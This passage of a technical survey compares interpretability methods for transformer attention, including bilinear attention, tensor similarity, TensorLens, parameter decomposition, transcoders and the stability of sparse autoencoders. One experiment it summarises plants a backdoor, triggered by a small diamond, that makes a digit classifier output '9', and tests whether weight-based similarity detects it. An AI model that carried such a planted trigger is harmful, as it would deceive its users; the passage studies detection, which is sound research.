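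Every term multiplies five entries of the residual stream, two from the destination token and three from the source token, so the layer is a polynomial of degree five. Rotary encoding doesn't change the degree.

Each attention layer multiplies the polynomial's degree by five, so two layers give degree 25 and twelve give about 244 million. Even one head's tensor has six indices, which means about 280 trillion entries for a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Researchers work with the small matrices that generate these tensors and never write out the tensors themselves.

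Removing softmax also changes what an attention weight means. Each weight no longer depends on the other tokens' scores, so adding a token leaves the existing weights the same. Adding a constant to every score now changes the weights, whereas softmax would cancel it. However, weights can be negative and needn't add up to one. Serret and colleagues make this point about a related design, noting that one can no longer read attention as selecting or averaging values.

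*On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) analyses softmax using the series $e^z = 1 + z + z^2/2 + \dots$. A bilinear head with two identical query-key matrices keeps only the $z^2$ term of this series and drops the normalisation. The paper also reports that no attention variant whose compute grows linearly with text length has matched softmax on downstream tasks. Bilinear attention may also fall short, since it can be computed in linear time too.

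### What the change costs

Making only the MLP layers bilinear raises the loss slightly. Pearce and colleagues trained small language models on the same data with bilinear layers and with SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models. The loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, and the SwiGLU models needed 6% less data to reach the same loss as the bilinear ones. When training time was held equal instead, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU.

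Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, changed the attention layers as well. Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU MLP layers with bilinear or softmax attention, and compared how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data than the standard one.

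That 4% figure is rough because it comes from one model per configuration, and bilinear attention had 10% more parameters because of its extra query-key matrices. The comparison is also by training steps rather than time, and softmax attention ran much faster because its code was optimised. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for softmax at that size. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. None of the models were evaluated on downstream tasks.

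Bilinear attention could eventually be cheaper on long texts. With head dimension $d$ and $n$ tokens, its cost can grow as $n d^3$ instead of $n^2 d$, so it needs less computation once $n$ exceeds $d^2$. For heads of 128 dimensions that is about 16,000 tokens. (Riggs gives 1,600, apparently a slip.)

The models weren't exact polynomials either, because Riggs normalised the queries and keys. There is a little evidence that such departures matter. *Reading Why* (2026) describes a small text classifier whose score splits exactly into contributions from individual words. Replacing its bilinear MLP with an ordinary nonlinear one left accuracy about the same, but the contributions no longer added up to the score, and their agreement with human annotators fell from 0.53 to 0.46. A softmax version didn't train well enough for a fair comparison.

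### Comparing models from their weights

The most developed use of these models so far is to measure how similar two of them are. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define a measure called tensor similarity. For single-layer models $f$ and $g$, it equals

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x)^\top g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}},$$

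where the averages run over random inputs $x$ with independent, normally distributed entries. Computing it requires no sampling, because the average of a polynomial over such inputs has an exact formula in terms of its coefficients. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, for example,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top Q_1 x)(x^\top Q_2 x)\big] = 2\,\text{tr}(Q_1Q_2) + \text{tr}(Q_1)\,\text{tr}(Q_2).$$

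The measure doesn't change when the weights change in ways that don't affect the function, such as reordering the hidden neurons, swapping $L$ and $R$, doubling $L$ and halving $D$, or changing the arbitrary coordinates inside an attention head. It also doesn't depend on the antisymmetric part of a bilinear layer or on any positive factor that scales the whole output. Two single-layer models score 1 only if their functions are proportional.

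For deeper models the full calculation requires too much computation, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. A similarity of 1 still shows that two deep models are equivalent, but a low similarity no longer shows that they differ. For example, two networks can both output $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, where one multiplies $x_1x_2$ by $x_3x_4$ and the other multiplies $x_1x_3$ by $x_2x_4$. The layer-by-layer formula gives them a similarity of 0, even though they compute the same function.

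#### The experiments

Most of the experiments use a single bilinear layer and no attention. In the clearest one, a model was trained to read house numbers in photographs, then trained further to add a backdoor that made it output "9" when a small black diamond appeared in a corner. The backdoor worked on 96% of marked images, while accuracy on clean images stayed high. The table shows how well each measure separated versions of the model from before and after the backdoor was added, calculated as the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

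| Measure | Separation |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best, but only if one already knows the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images, and its advantage over comparing raw weights is modest but grows when one looks at the right output.

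In a second experiment, the model learned the digits 0 to 8, then 9, and then trained without 9 until it forgot that digit. The part of the tensor for the output "9" then again resembled that of versions of the model that had never been trained on 9. In a third experiment, a model learning addition modulo 113 kept reorganising after its test accuracy had reached its maximum.

Only the last experiment involves attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters and compared 101 saved versions of it. Tensor similarity divided the training into several phases, whereas the other measures mostly separated the earliest versions from the rest. The researchers didn't investigate what changed between phases. Some of the changes may concern inputs that never occur in text, because tensor similarity weights all input directions equally.

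In a test on toy models, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the models' outputs for eight of nine kinds of input data. For the ninth, in which one input was always −10, the correlation fell to 0.61 because many of the weights no longer affected the output. Attention outputs in ordinary language models also make little use of many directions, so real text may resemble the ninth case more than the other eight.

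#### Why a similarity isn't an explanation

Tensor similarity compares two models with a single number, which doesn't show what either model does. It can be fairly high even when the models have nothing in common. The functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ depend on different inputs, but their similarity is $\tfrac13$ because neither is ever negative.

Tensor similarity could be more useful for checking an explanation than for finding one. It can measure how closely a proposed explanation, written as a small polynomial model, matches the original model on all inputs, including ones outside the data. This would address a weakness of sparse dictionaries, which can reproduce a model's outputs through a different computation. But a researcher must first propose the explanation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting that a function has changed than at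 identifying the components responsible.

### A tensor for each input

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, keep softmax and give up the idea of one tensor for all inputs. They run a standard transformer on a text $X$ and hold fixed everything that makes it nonlinear: the attention patterns, the scale factors in layer normalisation, and the ratio of each MLP neuron's output to its input. What remains is linear:

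$$F(X)[t,a] = \sum_{s,b} T_X[t,a,s,b]\;X[s,b].$$

Each entry of $T_X$ gives the influence of coordinate $b$ of input token $s$ on coordinate $a$ of output token $t$. For an attention layer alone, the tensor is $\sum_h A^{(h)}_{ts}\,W^{(h)}_{OV}[a,b]$, and multiplying the tensors of successive layers gives the tensor for the whole model. With 128 tokens of 768 dimensions, the full tensor has 9.7 billion entries, so Atad and colleagues compute only the part for one output token. They reduce each token pair's block of entries to a single number to compare the tensor with ordinary attention maps.

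Atad and colleagues used perturbation tests to check whether these numbers identify the tokens that matter. They masked up to 30% of the tokens, starting with those ranked most important, and measured how much the model's final vector changed. In the image classifier DeiT-Base, the best tensor version scored 0.82, while every older way of combining attention maps scored below 0.6. In BERT-Base, the best tensor version scored 0.158 and the older methods all scored below 0.09.

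The advantage mostly disappeared in models that predict the next token. The table compares the tensor with the best simple average of attention maps over heads and layers. All the averages shown also account for the values and the residual stream.

| Model | Best tensor version | Best average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 3.708 | 3.708 |
| Pico 570M | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.892 | 0.934 |

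Atad and colleagues suggest that such models rely mainly on nearby tokens, which makes the test less informative.

The relation tests measure whether a tensor computed from a few examples also works on new ones. For a relation such as "a teacher works at a school", Atad and colleagues averaged the tensors of three examples in Pythia 1B and applied the average to new subjects. On most relations, the averaged tensor predicted the model's answer more often than an earlier linear method by Hernandez and colleagues. On some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to chance. The earlier method was designed to start from a middle layer, but here it had to start from the input embeddings.

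The paper also proves a bound on the tensor's error when the input changes slightly, but the bound is weak. It equals the size of the change in the model's output plus a positive term, so predicting no change would satisfy it. The method doesn't account for how the attention patterns would shift, so it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

### Do the results carry over?

Almost nobody deploys tensor transformers, so their mechanisms may not exist in the models people use. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the restriction to multilinear models the main limitation of their work. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that gated layers with a nonlinearity remain the default, and that stacking their weights into a tensor gives an array with no meaning as a multilinear operation.

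Advocates reply that bilinear layers are very close to SwiGLU layers, which compute $D\,(\text{swish}(Lx)\odot(Rx))$. The only difference is the function $\text{swish}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, and setting $\beta = 0$ reduces it to $z/2$, which makes the layer bilinear. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) therefore proposed converting existing models to bilinear ones by fine-tuning.

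In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ steadily to zero in TinyLlama-1.1B over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that had the same extra training without the conversion, so perplexity was about 5% higher. The 400 million tokens of extra training were very few compared with the 3 trillion the model had already seen. They tried only one schedule and expect a better one to narrow the gap.

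This is a good answer for MLP layers but a weaker one for attention, because the converted TinyLlama still uses softmax. Standard heads rely on competition between tokens, both when a distractor such as "twitter" weakens a feature and when an idle head attends to the first token. A bilinear head would need a negative weight to reproduce the first effect and does not need the second. Explanations of where bilinear heads attend are therefore less likely to transfer than explanations of bilinear MLPs.

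A similar loss also doesn't show that a converted model works the same way as the original. Fine-tuning could preserve the old circuits or replace them, and Pearce and colleagues didn't compare the two models' circuits. Tensor similarity doesn't apply here because the original model isn't a polynomial. One could find a circuit in the converted model and test whether interventions on the same directions have the same effect in the original.

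Some advocates don't think transfer is necessary. Riggs argues that tensor transformers could be valuable as smaller, highly reliable models for particular tasks, even if they scale worse. *Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes* (2026) makes a similar case, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to define simplicity, features or circuits for these networks, and that adding constraints to make them interpretable could make them less efficient. An exact polynomial can still be split into terms in many ways, so removing softmax doesn't determine which terms to use as the units of an explanation.

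## What a fair comparison requires and what existing ones show

Tensor decompositions and sparse dictionaries are judged by different measures, and each tends to score well on its own measure. A fair comparison requires measures that apply to both and a decision about what counts as one piece of an explanation.

### Error, size and other measures

Researchers usually judge a CP or Tucker decomposition by its error in the weights and an autoencoder by its error in the activations. Neither measure works for both families, because an autoencoder has no weights that correspond to the layer's own, and a CP decomposition can have large weight errors that softmax cancels. Researchers can evaluate both families by measuring how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original. However, this measure is not very sensitive for attention, because even deleting a whole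 attention layer often raises the loss only slightly. For methods that explain where heads attend, the KL divergence between the real and reconstructed attention patterns is more informative.

An explanation should also be short. L0 is an incomplete measure of length, because it ignores how many elements there were to choose from. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) counts bits instead. Identifying one of $D$ dictionary elements takes $\log_2 D$ bits and recording its activation takes another $B$, so one token costs at most about

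$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

Braun and colleagues reached the same expression for components of a network's weights. In the GPT-2 example in *Interpretability as Compression*, which uses 7 bits per activation, a sparse autoencoder needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for writing out all 768 coordinates. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text would be useless, but it would have the best possible L0 because only one element is ever active. It needs 13,993 bits per token because the index is so long.

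The choice of unit can also reverse the ranking of the two families. For example, a layer with 12 heads and 768 dimensions might have two explanations of its attention scores. One has 300 CP terms that all heads share. The other has 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features, with 20 of each active on any token.

| | Shared CP terms | Query and key dictionaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active elements per query | 300 | 20 |
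| Bits per query | 2,400 | 365 |
| Numbers in the whole explanation | 464,400 | 7.4 million |

A CP term is nonzero on almost every token, so it needs no index, but its value can be negative and takes 8 bits. Each term consists of two 768-dimensional vectors and 12 head loadings, while each dictionary feature has one vector to read and one to write. Explanations of a single query are over six times shorter with the dictionaries, but a description of the whole layer is 16 times smaller with CP terms.

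Even a count in bits may measure the wrong thing. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a dictionary gives a short description of activations, while their own method gives a short description of the weights in use. They want a short description of the computation, but they know of no general measure for that.

Another common measure is stability, which is whether a method finds the same pieces when rerun from a different random start. This measure is easy to misuse when comparing families of methods. The SVD, for example, has no random start, so it returns the same directions every time, whether or not the model uses them. Stability can also come from the experimental setup. For example, *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the stability of archetypal autoencoders, a variant designed to be reproducible, to runs that shared an initialisation.

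People or language models assign interpretability scores. In intruder detection, for example, a judge sees several texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. Such scores can't distinguish components that behave alike. Lee and colleagues expect this problem with query-key components, since several may attend to the same token for different reasons.

The remaining test is whether an explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this by editing one MLP subcomponent involved in emoticons so that the model would complete ":" with "o". The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons and more elsewhere. They chose the example because it looked easy, and they didn't try the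 same edit with a transcoder, so the result doesn't help rank the two families.

### Parameter decomposition against transcoders

The closest large comparison is in the same paper, where Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parameter decomposition with per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to one MLP layer's output, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to the outputs of their own and all later MLP layers. They replaced all four MLP layers of their 67-million-parameter model at once and measured the rise in loss. They left the attention layers unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test either family on attention.

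They used three definitions of sparsity, for a good reason. In this model, a per-layer feature has 1,536 parameters (768 to read and 768 to write). A cross-layer feature has 2,688 on average, because it writes to between one and four layers. An MLP subcomponent has 3,840, because it connects the 768-dimensional residual stream to 3,072 neurons, and each MLP layer has two matrices to decompose. With invented numbers of active elements, the ranking can reverse completely:

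| | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | Parameter decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active per layer or matrix | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Active per MLP output | 16 | 40 | 14 |
| Active parameters per layer | 24,576 | 43,008 | 53,760 |

In the real experiment, parameter decomposition had the better trade-off between sparsity and loss on all three definitions. But it was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the transcoders were also trained on the final predictions, this advantage disappeared.

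The remaining difference was in robustness. A transcoder that replaces a later layer can take as input either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier replacements. Per-layer transcoders trained on clean activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on clean activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could accumulate. Those trained with accumulating errors raised it by 0.32 when errors could accumulate, but by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean activations. Parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings, and also when it replaced only one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating each layer. This seems right, and it is a good argument against choosing a method by its best loss. However, parameter decomposition was trained with random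 partial removals, so its training conditions were close to those of both tests.

The resources were also unequal. Parameter decomposition trained for 400,000 steps, each on 64 texts of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens in total, while each transcoder trained on 500 million. It also relies on a large separate network to determine which subcomponents are active, and none of the three definitions of sparsity counts that network.

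#### Feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, it often splits one broad feature into several narrower ones. This feature splitting makes the number of features depend on the dictionary's size instead of on the model. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the capacity of their method from half to four times the usual amount, and the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and loss. (The earlier figure of about 10,000 uses a different definition of "live".) In contrast, when the transcoders grew from about 4,000 features to about 32,000, the number of live ones grew almost in proportion.

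To check that the new features were fragments of old ones, they compared the directions that components write, and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the large one. The figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest parameter decompositions.

The stable count is good evidence, but the 2.7% figure is weaker. Subcomponents match only moderately even between runs of the same size, so many have no match above 0.5, let alone two.

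#### Interpretability and stability

A language model used as the judge in intruder detection found the subcomponents about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders when it ignored texts where a subcomponent's estimated importance was below 0.1. Transcoders trained on final predictions did worse.

The same pattern appears in stability. The average similarity between a component and its closest counterpart in another run was:

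| Method | Trained on layer outputs | Trained on final predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-layer transcoder | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Parameter decomposition | not tested | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Ordinary transcoders are clearly the most reproducible here, but among methods with the same training objective, parameter decomposition is slightly more reproducible. The objective seems to affect reproducibility more than whether a method decomposes weights or activations, so a comparison on attention would have to control for the objective.

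### Whether autoencoders find the same features twice

Reproducibility is a problem for sparse autoencoders more generally. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Just 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that such features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

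Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature comes back. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. About half the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

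| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The unstable features mattered less. Removing a set of them did much less damage to the model than removing a quarter as many stable ones, although the two sets were active about equally often in total. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

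The individual features changed from run to run, but the space they spanned hardly did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

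Block terms have the same ambiguity, so a comparison that matched only single directions would penalise both families for choices that the model doesn't determine. Measuring the overlap of subspaces as well would avoid this. The synthetic result shows that shared planes can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

A control experiment with a randomly initialised GPT-2 shows why stability is still worth measuring. Few features of the autoencoders trained on this model were stable, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Someone relying only on an interpretability score could therefore have missed that the model had learned nothing.

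Two dictionaries can preserve a model's predictions about equally well with mostly different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The autoencoders trained on less data came close to the reference in preserving the model's predictions. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. In the transcoder comparison, where training was unequal, more data might likewise have changed the transcoders' features more than their loss.

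### Baselines and extraction rules

Another open question is how much a learned dictionary improves on the units a model already has. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for the smallest circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject. They set everything outside a circuit to its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb form. They also removed the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

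Neurons looked like poor units in earlier studies partly because those studies used the MLP layer's output, which has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons were then enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, so the neuron circuits were as sparse as those from autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues argue that new dictionary methods should always be compared with neurons.

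Attention has no direct equivalent of this baseline. Each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinearity, which makes it a natural unit, whereas the coordinates inside an attention head are arbitrary. Whole heads and singular vectors are the obvious substitutes. The improved method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain where heads attend.

The jump between estimation methods suggests that rankings may depend on how researchers extract a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, give a more extreme example. They trained transformers to choose the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared circuits from an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The overlap between the ten most important heads in each was initially 0.67, on a scale from 0 (no shared heads) to 1 (the same ten). But many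 heads were tied in importance, and the software had broken ties by listing heads in order. Breaking the ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03.

Overlap between repeated extractions from a single model can also mislead without a random baseline. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Other choices mattered less. Treating each head's query and key sides as one unit rather than two changed the share of components in a circuit by at most 0.024 and left the order of the training conditions unchanged. Sheng and Fu recommend that studies report their selection rules, their treatment of ties and a random baseline.

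### No direct comparison on attention

Searches found no study that fits both a tensor decomposition (CP, Tucker or block-term) and a sparse dictionary to the same attention layer and compares them as explanations. Existing work compares one-head with many-head transcoders, and Lorsa with autoencoders, but all of these are dictionaries. Cordonnier et al. and Klein et al. fit tensor decompositions to attention, but to save parameters rather than to explain it.

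The gap isn't surprising. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* ranks interpretability as the second least developed of the seven areas it covers, ahead of only tokenization, where it found no tensor methods. It gives no comparison table for interpretability because the few existing studies analyse different objects. It notes that tensor factors don't automatically correspond to topics, grammatical roles or other meaningful variables. It finds results hard to compare even for compression, which has many more papers, because baselines, datasets and amounts of tuning differ.

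### An experiment that would settle more

Layer 5 of GPT-2 small would be a good place to start, because it has no rotary encoding and tests that didn't depend on a dictionary have already shown how its two induction heads differ.

Tensor methods usually fit linear terms to weights, while dictionaries fit nonlinear features to text. To separate these two differences, the experiment should also fit linear CP and block terms to attention patterns on real text. The other candidates would be bilinear sparse dictionaries, query-key diagonalisation and parameter decomposition for the query-key side, and attention-output autoencoders, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa for the output side. Including each head's own SVD, with the same total number of terms, would test whether sharing terms between heads helps.

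A fair comparison would give every method the same text, a similar amount of compute, the same budget of bits per token, and the same rule for dropping terms that a token doesn't need. Without that rule, CP would use up its budget on terms that are nonzero but irrelevant. The comparison should also report the size of the whole explanation alongside the bits per token, since the methods can rank differently on the two measures.

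Real text can't show whether a method has found the right units, so the experiment also needs layers with a known structure. One could write the weights of a 12-head layer so that it contains 300 comparisons, each in two heads with different loadings. That makes 50 per head, which fits within the 64 available dimensions. If the comparisons also meet the conditions for a unique CP decomposition, a good fitting algorithm should recover all of them. A second layer could learn to match several thousand sparse features in overlapping directions, where dictionaries should have the advantage. A third could contain comparisons that need several dimensions each, and a fourth could give each query feature several partners. Using only one of these layers would favour whichever method has the same form as that layer.

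Scoring would combine the share of planted comparisons that each method recovers, the overlap of subspaces, and the agreement between several random starts, all measured against random baselines. On the real layer, the main test would be to use each method to predict how every head's attention pattern changes when a particular direction is removed from the residual stream that the heads read, and then to run the model to check. Doing this on both ordinary text and unusual inputs, such as random repeated tokens, would test the claim that explanations built from weights are more reliable on inputs unlike the training data. If shared CP terms predicted these changes no better than the same number of separate singular terms, the case for treating the heads as one tensor would fail for that layer, even if the terms were easy to read.
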